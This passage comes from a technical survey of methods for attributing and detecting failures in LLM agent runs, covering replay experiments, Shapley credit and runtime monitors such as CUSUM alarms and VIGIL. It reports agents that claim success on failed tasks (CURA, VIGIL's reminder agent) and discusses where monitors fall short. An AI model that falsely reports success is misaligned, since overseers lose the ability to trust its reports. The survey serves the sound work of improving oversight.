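| Provenance swap | The text stays identical but has a different apparent source | The figure of €28 seems to come from the user instead of the price tool |
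| Placebo history | Harmless text of the same length replaces the content | The earlier messages concern an unrelated, correct order |
| Counterfactual injection | An error, outdated value or summary appears where there was none | A run with the correct price receives the figure of €28 |

Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a provenance-swap experiment in which attributing the same wrong claim to a user, a tool or a memory, instead of to the model's own thoughts, raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23–93 percentage points.

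Editing the history doesn't change the outside world. If the history shows €34 but the saved draft still contains €28, the checker receives a combination that no ordinary run would produce. To measure the full effect of the outdated price, the investigator has to restart before step 2 or correct both the history and the draft.

### Resampling one step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents an open-source tool for such experiments. The tool treats a run as a structural causal model, in which each action depends on what the agent has seen so far and each tool result depends on the action. It can draw a new action from the agent's model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch the agent to another model. The agent then makes all later decisions afresh.

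Attribution starts with the simplest of these operations, resampling a step from the unchanged model. For each step k, the tool keeps the earlier actions as recorded, resamples step k and runs the agent to the end. It repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original result. Because the continuations vary by chance, the tool reports a confidence interval for each effect.

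A large effect at step k does not show that step k was at fault, because re-running step k also re-runs every later step. Suppose the price tool always returns €28 and the checker compares prices in one run out of ten. Re-running from step 2 produces the same €28, but the checker gets another chance to notice it, so 10% of the continuations succeed. Re-running from step 3 or step 4 gives the same result. By step 5 the checker has already approved the draft, so no continuation succeeds.

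Shah therefore blames the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, which he calls the point of commitment. In the example this is step 4, which the inevitability rule also selects. Finding it takes many continuations, because with 20 per step there is a 12% chance that none succeeds at step 4.

Resampling tests only the agent's decisions. It cannot expose the price tool's outdated list, because the price tool returns the same figure however often the searcher calls it. To test the list, the investigator has to use a different operation and replace €28 with €34.

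### Sharing credit between two steps

Correcting either the searcher or the checker can save the keyboard order, so testing the two steps separately counts part of the benefit twice.

Suppose an investigator restarts the purchase at step 2 many times under four conditions. Correcting step 2 means supplying €34, and correcting step 4 means making the checker open the supplier's page. These invented numbers give the share of continuations that end with a correct order:

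| Steps corrected | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Step 2 | 0.8 |
| Step 4 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 |

On its own, correcting step 2 adds 0.7 and correcting step 4 adds 0.8. These effects sum to 1.5, but correcting both steps adds only 0.8. The Shapley value resolves this by averaging each step's contribution over the two orders in which one could make the corrections:

φ₂ = ½ [(0.8 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.9)] = 0.35

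φ₄ = ½ [(0.9 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.8)] = 0.45

The two shares add up to 0.8, the combined effect. Each share measures responsibility averaged over both orders of repair, so it can differ from the benefit of the next repair. For example, once a developer has repaired the price tool, correcting the checker adds only 0.1, although the checker's share is 0.45.

Shah computes these values by keeping some steps as recorded and resampling the others. Because the tool removes no steps, it avoids the objection of Zhu and colleagues that many combinations of an agent's components could not work at all. A long run still has too many combinations to test them all, so the tool samples random orders until it reaches a set budget, which makes the shares less precise.

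To check the method, Shah built a small artificial model in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. The stated total effect of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong in 30% of new draws, so both go wrong in 9%, compared with 100% in the recorded failure. The two steps contribute equally, so each one's exact share is 0.455. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for them, and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. In another artificial model with three steps, resampling correctly identified the middle step as pivotal.

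These tests show that the calculations work when the causal structure is simple and known, but not how accurately the tool diagnoses real agents, whose steps may depend on one another in many more ways. The demonstrations also use simulated tools, because Shah excludes real tools with side effects.

### Replacing a step until the run succeeds

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, do not estimate a success rate for each step. A language model proposes K small corrections to the step, and the method checks whether any of them turns the failure into a success. Let V be 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, and let τ[i ← s′] be the run after the correction s′ replaces step i. The causal responsibility score is

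CRS(i) = max { V(τ[i ← s′₁]), …, V(τ[i ← s′_K]) }

so one success in K attempts is enough to mark the step as a cause.

On four benchmarks with K = 3, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). The repair rate ranged from 21.9% on SealQA Hard, which requires web searches, to 52.4% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, the method repaired 41.2%. A simpler method, in which the model criticised and rewrote its whole answer, repaired 80.3%, though with larger edits.

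The researchers fully tested repairs by execution only on the programming tasks, where they ran the repaired code. On the other three benchmarks, a language model predicted or graded the outcome. People audited 30 repairs from each of the two browsing benchmarks and confirmed 90.9% and 86.2% of those they could judge.

The prompt for proposing corrections also includes the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without that answer, the success rate of individual proposals fell by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard and 6 points on MedBrowseComp, a set of medical questions. The rate hardly changed on GSM8K and rose by 6 points on MBPP. Some of the repairs on the browsing tasks may therefore have worked because the proposal contained information the agent never had.

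The choice of K also affects how many steps appear to be causes. Suppose that continuations of a failed run succeed by luck 10% of the time, as in the purchase example, and that the run contains 20 harmless steps:

| Attempts per step (K) | Chance of marking a harmless step as a cause | Harmless steps marked on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 27% | 5.4 |
| 5 | 41% | 8.2 |
| 10 | 65% | 13.0 |

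A larger K cannot remove a step from the list of causes, because the score records only the best attempt. A larger K also gives the model more chances to write a correction that contains the solution.

Bonagiri and colleagues report that raising K above 3 repairs few additional runs, but this result does not cover how many steps are blamed. In a separate test with K = 5 on 100 failed GSM8K runs, 615 of the 825 steps examined had at least two successful replacements, so an average of at least six steps per run would count as causes. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that most repaired runs had only one or two causes.

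The paper's precision score does not settle the matter, because it counts a marked step as correct if some replacement made the run succeed, which is the same condition used to mark the step. By that definition precision should always be 1, so the reported values of 0.68–0.84 must reflect an additional check that the definition omits.

*Tracing the Cascade* (Feng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar criterion to scientific agents. The system corrects a selection of false claims in the trace, and if the answer is still wrong, it changes or enlarges the selection. Once the answer becomes right, it certifies the corrected claims as the root cause, which it did in 65 of 141 failed runs. Correcting more claims at once is more likely to repair the answer but makes it harder to tell which claim mattered.

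### Testing a proposed explanation

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, first re-examined the labels of 29 runs in Who&When and considered 14 of them uncertain. In nine of the 14, the system had attempted the task several times, with a possible error in each attempt. In seven, the researchers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. The researchers therefore judge a diagnosis by whether acting on it improves the run, not by whether it matches a label.

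DoVer works in four stages:

1. A language model divides the log into attempts, each of which begins with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model names a suspected component and step and gives a reason.
3. Another prompt turns this explanation into an edit to the plan or to the orchestrator's instructions.
4. The system restores the run to that point, applies the edit and continues.

If the run now succeeds, the result supports the explanation. If the system carried out the edit faithfully and the run still fails, the result counts against the explanation. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

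With Magentic-One, the edits turned 18% of failures on AssistantBench and 28% on GAIA into successes. With another framework, AG2, they fixed 49% of failures on GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems. In the Magentic-One experiments, DoVer supported or refuted 30–60% of its explanations. Many remained undecided, partly because the edits only change messages and plans and can't add a missing ability, such as searching within a web page.

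A successful edit also does not prove that the suspected step was wrong. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same failure. In the purchase example, telling the buyer to open the supplier's page would fix the order, even though the buyer was not at fault.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a diagnosis and uses the result to revise it. The method selects a suspicious step, inserts a repair message written for that diagnosis and continues the run. If the outcome changes, the method uses the contrast between the failed and repaired runs as evidence for its final attribution. It is intended for silent failures.

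REFLECT also includes placebo and wrong-step controls, but according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the main test ran the agent at temperature 0 and the controls ran it at 0.2. Temperature sets how random the model's word choices are, so part of any difference between the repairs and the controls could come from the difference in temperature.

### What placebos and wrong-step controls add

An unchanged continuation shows how often a run recovers without any correction. *ReplayRCA* (2026) compares every corrected action with the agent's original action, restored at the same step in the same way. It runs five continuations of each and defines causal repair as

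success rate with the corrected action − success rate with the original action

In the purchase, correcting step 2 gives 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Without the subtraction, the result would include the 10% of orders that succeed without the correction. With five continuations of each kind, the measured rates can change only in steps of 20 percentage points, so a single run gives a rough estimate. Averages over many runs are more informative.

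*MASIF* (2026) repaired implicit failures, which are faulty steps that do not stop the run, and compared the results with unchanged continuations from the same point. Repairs rescued clearly more failed runs than unchanged continuations did in four of seven configurations. With the MathChat agent system on GSMPlus problems, however, unchanged continuations alone rescued 42.1% of the failures, and repairs had no clear additional benefit.

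This makes DoVer's 49% on GSMPlus difficult to interpret. The two studies may differ in models, agents and the selection of failures, so simply subtracting one figure from the other would be unreliable. But if a similar share of DoVer's failures would have recovered without an edit, its explanations account for little of the 49%.

Repeating the original action controls for chance and the effect of the restart. A placebo message also controls for the effect of receiving any new message. For example, "Please continue carefully" might cause the checker to open the supplier's page even though the message doesn't mention prices. If the placebo works as well as a detailed diagnosis, the details were unnecessary.

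A wrong-step control tests whether the fault lies at the suspected step. The investigator applies an equally helpful correction at another step and compares the success rates. If the message "The supplier charges €34" corrects the order as often after step 3 as after step 2, it works because it supplies the right price, and its success does not show that the fault lies at step 2.

Comparisons between diagnoses also need a common restart point, so that a poor choice of restart point doesn't obscure the differences between them. *CUADebug* (2026), which repairs agents that operate a computer, restarts the agent one step before a human-identified error in most conditions. These results therefore measure how useful the advice is once someone has located the error, not whether the method can locate it.

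Re-executing an agent's recorded commands, without calling a model, is enough to answer some questions. *VERSE* (2026) does this for software tasks. It removes steps from a failed run and keeps the shorter version only if the same tests fail. Of 235 shortened runs, 230 still contained at least one of the agent's edits. In the other five, the tests failed without any edit, so a harmful edit was not needed to explain the failure. This method avoids random variation in the model's output, but it cannot show what the agent would have done after a different action.

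### Whether the restored run is the same run

All these experiments assume that the investigator can restore the agent's original state. A replay certificate is the measured rate at which restored runs match the original run when nothing is changed. *Tracing the Cascade* instead calls the preservation of earlier context and memory an "architectural guarantee", which describes how the software should work but doesn't measure whether it does.

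Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured agreement in AgentCE-Bench, an environment whose tools can fail at random. They used a fixed program in place of a language model, so that any difference had to come from the environment. The program knew the right next action and retried failed calls. At 24 different states, they compared the live run with continuations from a restored or rebuilt state. The table gives the number of states in which the continuation diverged:

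| Method of returning to the state | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Start again with the same random seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Re-execute the recorded steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restore an identical snapshot with the same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restore the snapshot and the position in the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots did not record the position in the random number stream, so each new process started from the beginning of the sequence. As a result, the five copies of each snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states. Only comparing the copies with the live run, or with a run rebuilt from the beginning, revealed the problem.

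The final grades did not differ in any of these comparisons, because the program kept retrying until its calls succeeded. An investigator who checked only the grades would have concluded that the replay was perfect.

An investigator needs exact replay to claim that a particular run would have succeeded after one correction. To estimate how often a correction helps, it can be enough for restored and live runs to have the same probability of each outcome. The snapshots diverged for 0.38 and 0.83 of states, close to the 0.45 and 0.84 that the researchers estimated for two independent random sequences. They therefore looked more like new random trials than systematically distorted runs. However, five copies that encounter the same tool failures are not five independent trials.

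Exact replay may be impossible when another company hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and none of the four comparable pairs of responses matched. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. Four pairs is a tiny sample, but providers can process identical requests differently depending on the hardware and on what else is running. For hosted models, a certificate has to compare how often each outcome occurs over repeated runs.

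Pakhomov and Nijkamp state that none of the intervention methods they reviewed reports the certificate its conclusions require. *ReplayRCA*, which they do not discuss, comes closer. Before changing anything, it re-executes all the recorded actions in a deterministic environment and checks that every observation is identical. This is a strong test of the visible history, but two states that have produced the same observations so far can still behave differently later.

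Some systems cannot pass any such test. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) lists hidden state, irreversible actions and changing external services as limits on what an experimenter can restore. In the purchase example, a change in the supplier's price since the original run would make the comparison unreliable even if the agent's own state were restored exactly.

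### How many failures can be reproduced

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, a November 2026 audit by two independent researchers, measured how the answer depends on the definition of a match. They took all 71 failures from an old collection of 147 AppWorld runs and executed the recorded code again without calling a model. In one version they set the random seed once at the start, and in the other they reset it before every interaction. A run counted as reproduced only if two new executions both met the criterion:

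| What had to match | Seed set once | Seed reset before every interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test results | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The gap of 26 runs shrinks to 4 when printed text is ignored and disappears when only the test results count. One run exceeded the time limits, so its final state is unknown.

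Most of the mismatches in printed text came from login tokens. With the seed set once, 25 runs stopped matching because the tokens had different expiry times. When the researchers ran the rest of the code, 24 of these runs reached the recorded database state and test results, so counting those 24 as failed restorations would overstate how often restoration failed in this comparison.

Ignoring the text is not safe in general, because a live agent reads a tool's output and may change its next action, while the recorded code runs the same way whatever the tool prints. The four remaining differences also went beyond formatting. The databases contained different rows for the phone application even though the printed output and test results matched.

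A run can also pass the strictest of these checks and still behave differently later. In one case, two reconstructions had matching outputs, databases and test results. The researchers then made the same password-reset request in each. The responses matched, but the databases then contained different data. Aligning the random streams removed the difference. In another test on the same run, a program logged out with its current token and then tried to use an earlier one. One reconstruction accepted the old token and let the program change a playlist, while the other rejected it.

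The choice of method also determines which failures can be studied. With the seed set once, only 1 of the 30 runs with at least two login requests passed the strict check, as did none of the 20 that used several applications. Resetting the seed raised these counts to 27 and 18. All 41 runs with no more than one login request passed either way. A benchmark that discards unmatched runs could therefore test diagnosers mainly on simpler failures. Repeated logins, long runs and the use of several applications tend to occur together, so the audit cannot separate their effects.

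### The unmeasured effect on diagnosis

The 9 and 20 divergent states and the gap of 26 runs show that restoration needs checking, but neither study measured how often imperfect restoration leads an investigator to blame the wrong step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran no language model in their replay test, and the AppWorld audit executed recorded code without asking a diagnoser to find the fault.

The effect could be small when both continuations start from the same restored copy, because any missing state is missing from both. The comparison would still show what the correction does in that copy, but not necessarily what it would have done in the original run.

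The effect could be large if the missing state caused the failure. Suppose the price tool kept its old list only in memory and loads the current one when restarted. The restored run would then get the price of €34 and usually succeed without any correction. An investigator who tested only a corrected checker would see a success and blame step 4. An unchanged continuation would also succeed, a sign that the restored run no longer contained the original fault.

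To measure the effect directly, researchers could restore each of a set of failures with known causes twice, once with a piece of hidden state and once without it. They could then apply the same diagnostic method to both versions and count how often it identifies a different step.

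## Alarms raised while the agent is running

An investigator who re-runs an agent from the middle starts from a finished run that has already failed. An alarm has to come earlier, which in the keyboard purchase means before the buyer places the order at step 5.

### Judging an unfinished run

A live monitor has only a partial trace, and it must detect a fault before the fault causes damage. The maximum detection delay in Sampath and colleagues' diagnosability condition must therefore be smaller than the number of steps left before the damage. The run's outcome is also still unknown, so the monitor cannot use methods such as AgentRx, which need a run known to have failed.

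An agent's own reports are poor evidence of whether it is succeeding. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The agent failed 71 of them and ended 64 of those runs by claiming success. *BAGEN* (2026) tested whether models can tell during a run that they will run out of budget before solving the task. On runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little time remained to intervene.

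An external monitor has to estimate how likely the run is to fail and then decide whether to alert now or wait for more evidence. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) separates the two tasks, so a safety-critical service can alert early and a busy support desk can wait longer, using the same risk estimate. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trains a monitor on past runs labelled as successes or failures so it can warn from partial traces. This requires labelled failures, which a new deployment does not have.

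### Learning from healthy runs only

A one-class monitor avoids that requirement. It learns what healthy runs look like and scores a new run by its distance from them.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built such a monitor from a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally. Let h_t be the list of d activations just before the agent acts at step t. From trusted successful runs, they calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each activation. The score of a step is

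z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖ / √d

This is the typical deviation per activation, measured in standard deviations, and it is close to 1 for an ordinary step. The run's score combines its highest z_t with two other signals when available: whether a tool returned an error, and how far the text is from that of trusted runs. The monitor flags a run if its score exceeds a threshold that only 10% of trusted runs exceed.

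Naagarajan and Streif tested the activation score on 660 τ-bench runs, of which only 64 succeeded. Its AUROC, the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, was 0.787, compared with 0.716 for step count and 0.640 for transcript length. In a test that also included runs from a second collection, the activation score's AUROC fell to 0.624 among runs without tool errors. They scored complete runs, so these figures do not show how early an alarm would have come.

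A one-class monitor detects unusual behaviour, whether or not it is a fault. An unfamiliar but harmless request can raise its score, and a fault that was already present in the training runs will look normal.

### The CUSUM alarm

Many faults make each step only slightly unusual. A monitor with a separate threshold for every step then has to choose between missing them and raising frequent false alarms. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations instead. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for continuous inspection:

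S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), with S_0 = 0

Here x_t is the deviation at step t, scaled so that it averages about zero in healthy runs. The allowance k is subtracted at every step, so small fluctuations do not accumulate. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t passes a threshold h. With k = 0.5 and h = 2.5, five steps could go as follows:

| Step | Deviation x_t | S_{t−1} + x_t − k | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
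| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0 + 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.7 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.8 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.8 | 2.8, alarm |

No single deviation exceeds 1.6, so a monitor that flagged individual steps above 2 would have missed the problem. The zero in the formula, which takes effect at step 1, keeps a long healthy stretch from driving the sum far below zero. Otherwise, the sum would have to climb back up after a later fault began, which would delay the alarm.

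The sum takes time to reach the alarm threshold of 2.5. If a fault raises the deviation to 1.5 per step, the sum grows by 1 per step and needs three steps to pass the threshold. If the run ends two steps after the fault, there is no alarm.

### The source of the 71% figure

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) combines CUSUM with echo state networks, which are neural networks that retain a memory of earlier inputs. Their internal connections are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. The monitor uses several of these networks, trained on healthy runs, and takes about 200 microseconds per step. Its alarm threshold is based on the highest score in each healthy run, so the false-alarm rate is measured per run.

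The abstract reports a detection rate of 71% at a false-alarm budget of 5%, with an AUROC of 0.872, and attributes the result to 2,823 recorded runs. In the body of the paper, however, the matching figures (70.7% detection, an actual false-alarm rate of 4.4% and the same AUROC) come from simulated telemetry. The simulator generates the measurements for each step directly, including the signature of each fault, without using a language model. The paper explicitly bases no claims about deployment on this simulation.

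Results on real runs are weaker. In one comparison, the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%). On a small set of runs sampled at a high temperature, it flagged 36% of the healthy ones, even when its reference came from runs at the same temperature. A monitor calibrated on one model had an AUROC of 0.527 on another, hardly better than chance, but reached 0.885 after recalibration on the new model.

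A second simulated result also fell when measured values replaced assumed ones. In this design, the lightweight monitor decides when to call a language-model judge. The simulation assumed that the judge would recognise 90% of failures, but Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 54.8% in a test on recorded runs. With the measured rates, the combined system kept only 43% of the detections that judging every step would give, down from 82%.

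Memory helps a monitor more when the run continues for longer after the fault begins. The echo state networks gained 0.09 over a monitor that treats each step separately when at most three steps followed the start of the fault, and 0.40 when at least nine did.

Some faults do not show up in the telemetry. A wrong but well-formed number, such as the €28 in the purchase, does not change the timing, length or pattern of the agent's actions. The paper therefore adds fixed checks, which recompute a run's total from the tool results and confirm that the agent made every required call. On 120 new runs, the checks caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. Like AgentRx's constraints, they would expose the missing page request in the purchase but not the outdated price.

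### A limit on false alarms per run

Kumar and colleagues set the threshold with a statistical guarantee. Their CUSUM adds up six signals, including the length of the model's output, phrases such as "not working" in its reasoning, and screens that differ from those expected in a successful run. They fit the scores on some successful runs and use others to choose the threshold. They start from a very high value and lower it as long as an exact test shows, with 95% confidence, that no more than a chosen share α of successful runs would ever raise an alarm. If even the highest value fails the test, the procedure certifies no threshold.

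The test needs enough healthy runs. If none of n independent healthy runs raises an alarm, the 95% upper limit u on the false-alarm rate satisfies

(1 − u)^n = 0.05

Certifying a rate of 10% therefore takes at least 29 healthy runs without an alarm. A rate of 5% takes 59, and 1% takes 299.

With α at 10%, the alarm caught 42.3% of failures, a median of 31 steps before the end, and flagged 6.6% of successful runs. Failed runs tend to be longer, so Kumar and colleagues compared it with alarms based only on output tokens or the number of steps. The table gives the percentage of failures caught, with the figures for the full alarm measured on data held out from calibration:

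| Permitted false-alarm rate | Full alarm | Output tokens | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 27 | 18 |
| 10% | 41 | 34 | 34 |
| 20% | 56 | 38 | 47 |

The extra signals help at the two looser settings, but at 5% the token count alone does slightly better. With only 71 failures, a difference of three percentage points is about two runs.

The alarm's detection rate also varied widely between tasks. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, where a struggling agent repeats the same steps. It caught 22% of failures in the browser and none on media-player or document tasks, where failed runs tended to end quickly with a confident claim of success. The keyboard purchase, with its five orderly steps, is an example of such a quick failure.

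The guarantee covers only false alarms, and it holds only while healthy runs resemble those used for calibration. When a stronger model took over the planning, the false-alarm rate tripled.

### When failures are rare

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose an operator monitors 10,000 runs and 2% of them fail. A monitor that catches 71% of failures flags 142 of the 200 failed runs. If it also flags 5% of healthy runs, that adds 490 false alarms from the other 9,800. Only 22% of the 632 alarms are correct.

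That calculation uses the simulated figures. The next table repeats it with rates measured on real runs:

| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo state networks, simulated (71% and 5%) | 142 | 490 | 22% |
| CURA with α at 10% (42.3% and 6.6%) | 85 | 647 | 12% |
| Behavioural monitor on real runs (54% and 17%) | 108 | 1,711 | 6% |

In CURA's experiment, 20% of the runs failed and about 30 of 49 alarms (61%) were correct. The same alarm would be correct less often in a system that fails less often, so the 61% cannot be carried over to a system that usually works.

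The rates must also be per run. If the 5% applied to each step and the steps were independent, a healthy run of 30 steps would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. The operator would receive about 7,700 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of alarms would be right.

Whether 22% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such scores to rank runs for human review. The 632 flagged runs include 142 failures, whereas 632 random runs would include about 13. If an alarm triggers an automatic response, an operator might want at least half of the alarms to be right. With 71% detection, that requires a false-alarm rate below 1.45%. By the formula above, certifying that rate takes more than 200 healthy runs with no alarms.

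### What acting on an alarm costs

An intervention can rescue a failing run, but it can also disrupt one that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, put this into a formula. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it breaks. The success rate then changes by

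p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d).

In one study, a critic, a small language model trained to predict failure, reached an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several sources, an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% of questions correctly without the critic and between 35% and 39% with it. Agents based on two other models lost less accuracy or none.

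In a pilot of 50 tasks on ALFWorld, a simulated household, Qwen-3-8B gave r ≈ 12% and d ≈ 56%, so intervention should help only if more than 82% of runs fail. In the pilot, 89% failed, and on the full set of 202 tasks the best method raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before letting a monitor intervene.

In the example with 632 alarms, suppose intervening rescues half of the 142 failing runs. It breaks even if it ruins 71, or 14%, of the 490 healthy runs it interrupts. When Kumar and colleagues re-ran 46 successful tasks that their alarm had flagged, with a stronger model ready to step in, 8 of them (17%) failed. Some of these would probably have failed on any second attempt, but the failure rate is close to the 14% break-even point. Similarly, three banking tasks succeeded only without AgentTether's interventions.

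A less intrusive response is to withhold the result instead of altering the run. Kumar and colleagues ranked finished runs by risk and set aside the riskiest fifth, which contained 52% of the failures. The remaining runs had a success rate of 88.2%, compared with 80.3% overall. This method applies abstention to whole runs, and someone still has to deal with the runs set aside.

The fixed checks in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* avoided most of this problem because they flagged no correct runs. When a check failed, the system restored the run to an earlier step and told the agent which check had failed. This rescued 45% of 55 failed runs, compared with 16% for a restart without a message. Across all 120 runs, the success rate rose from 52% to 73%.

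### Faults in places the agent rarely visits

All these alarms can only detect a fault that affects the run. *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?*, by Peiying Zhu and Sidi Chang, examines faults that have no visible effect because the agent hardly ever enters the situations where they matter. Their simulated agent sets hotel prices according to the time, the remaining inventory and market conditions. Each combination is a cell with its own price. Zhu and Chang group the cells into 24 regions and simulate three levels of demand, which gives 72 units to monitor.

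They planted faults by shifting the price in some cells by one level. Let o_c be the number of times that the healthy agent visits cell c, and let S_d be the set of cells that the fault changes in direction d, up or down. The affected traffic is

τ_d = (sum of o_c over the cells in S_d) / (sum of o_c over all cells in the region)

and τ is the average of the two directions. Suppose that a region has four cells with 900, 80, 15 and 5 visits. A fault in the last three changes 75% of the cells but only 10% of the traffic. A fault in the first cell alone changes 25% of the cells and 90% of the traffic.

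Before looking for a fault, the monitor applies two gates. The data come in 15 batches of 160 simulated runs each.

- The reference gate admits a unit if the healthy agent visited it at least 12 times in at least 14 of the 15 batches.
- The runtime gate compares healthy and current data batch by batch. Both must contain at least 12 visits in the same batch, again in at least 14 of the 15.

The words "in the same batch" matter because the monitor abstains if the healthy data fall short in one batch and the current data in another. Each then has 14 good batches, but only 13 comparisons are possible. The monitor decides to abstain by counting visits, whereas Bollig's "?" verdict requires a model of all possible runs.

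The reference gate admitted 55 of the 72 units, covering 20 of the 24 regions. Of those 55 units, 54 then passed the runtime gate. To measure false admissions, Zhu and Chang compared healthy data with other healthy data and counted the regions in which the monitor still found a stable difference. They found none in the 20 regions, which puts the 95% upper limit on the false admission rate at 13.9%, below the 20% maximum they had set in advance. A single false admission would have raised the limit to 21.6% and failed the test. The limit assumes that the regions are independent, although they share a simulator and its random seeds.

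For planted faults, detection depended strongly on traffic:

| Target share of traffic affected | Faults in randomly chosen cells | Faults mainly in busy cells |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 of 54 | 0 of 54 |
| 30% | 17 of 54 | 13 of 54 |
| 50% | 37 of 54 | 35 of 54 |
| 75% | 52 of 54 | 49 of 54 |
| 95% | 54 of 54 | 54 of 54 |

A statistical model based on affected traffic predicted these detections better than one based on the number of changed cells, with a 29.3% lower negative log-likelihood (a measure of prediction error). The gates establish that the agent visits a region often enough, but the first row of the table shows that a fault in the region's less-visited cells can still go undetected, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that an admitted region is healthy.

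A change in demand can resemble a fault because it alters where the agent goes. The system has a separate detector for these changes, and it triggers a new count of visits instead of a fault alarm. The detector responded in 29 of 30 batches with changed demand and in none of the 15 without.

Zhu and Chang originally planned to compare ways of finding the smallest set of faulty regions, using the hitting sets from Reiter's theory. In all 12 development scenarios, an exact search and a simple approximation gave the same answer, because the tests that produced the evidence had already singled out the planted fault. The final experiment therefore shows when a monitor can detect a change within a region, but it did not test localisation, which is whether the monitor could identify the right region among several.

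The gates also require many healthy runs. The hotel simulation used 2,400 for the reference alone. A language-model agent can encounter far more situations than a pricing table has cells, so someone would first have to group them into regions that the agent visits often enough to count.

### Monitoring a fleet across runs

Some problems appear only over many runs, such as an agent that becomes slightly slower every day. VIGIL is a system for this kind of maintenance. As Cruz (2025), in *VIGIL*, describes it, the system reads an agent's log, typically covering the past 12 to 24 hours, and uses fixed rules to turn each event into a signal with a cause and an intensity between 0 and 1. The signals have names such as "frustration" and "relief", but these are only labels for outcomes such as a failed or completed call. A signal of intensity I has faded after t hours to

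I · 0.5^(t/12)

so an intensity of 0.9 falls to 0.45 after 12 hours. If the same signal recurs within five minutes, the system strengthens the existing entry instead of adding a new one. Other fixed thresholds sort the signals into strengths, opportunities and failures, and the system then proposes changes to the agent's instructions and code.

The first test of VIGIL used one artificial agent that set reminders and a log of 12 events. VIGIL detected that the agent reported success before the reminder service confirmed anything, and that the confirmations arrived 97 seconds late on average. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026) classifies VIGIL as a precursor to real runtime control because it works mainly outside the agent's loop and acts after a failure. In the purchase example, VIGIL might stop the next order at an outdated price, but not the first.

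A later evaluation, which Cruz presented at ICML in 2026, covers a fleet of 20 agents with 7 episodes each and 3 random seeds. Only VIGIL detected new classes of failure, at the fourth episode. Two of the systems it was compared with detected none, including AgentSpec, which enforces rules that developers write in advance and so could hardly recognise a failure that nobody had anticipated. All four systems had a false-positive rate of 0%.

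How much the 0% shows depends on the number of independent healthy cases behind it. The formula for zero alarms gives these limits:

| Independent healthy cases, none flagged | 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 140 | 2.1% |
| 420 | 0.7% |

The evaluation contains 420 agent-episodes, but the last row would apply only if all of them were healthy and independent. Each agent's seven episodes resemble one another, and VIGIL's detections were identical for all three seeds. Cruz takes the identical detections as evidence that the diagnosis is reliable by design. They show that the fixed rules give consistent results, but the repetitions add little information about how often the rules would be wrong on other agents. Counting each agent once gives at most 20 healthy cases, so the data are compatible with a false-positive rate as high as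 14%, or higher if some of the agents were faulty.

The other three systems also raised no false alarms, so the 0% false-alarm rate does not distinguish VIGIL from them. A harder test would include many healthy agents whose behaviour changes for harmless reasons, such as a new model version or a seasonal rise in requests.

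## Fault surveys, field monitoring and incident investigations

Researchers set up most of the runs described so far and often chose the faults too. Records from systems in everyday use can show which faults people encounter, but only those that someone noticed and wrote down.

### Faults that developers report and fix

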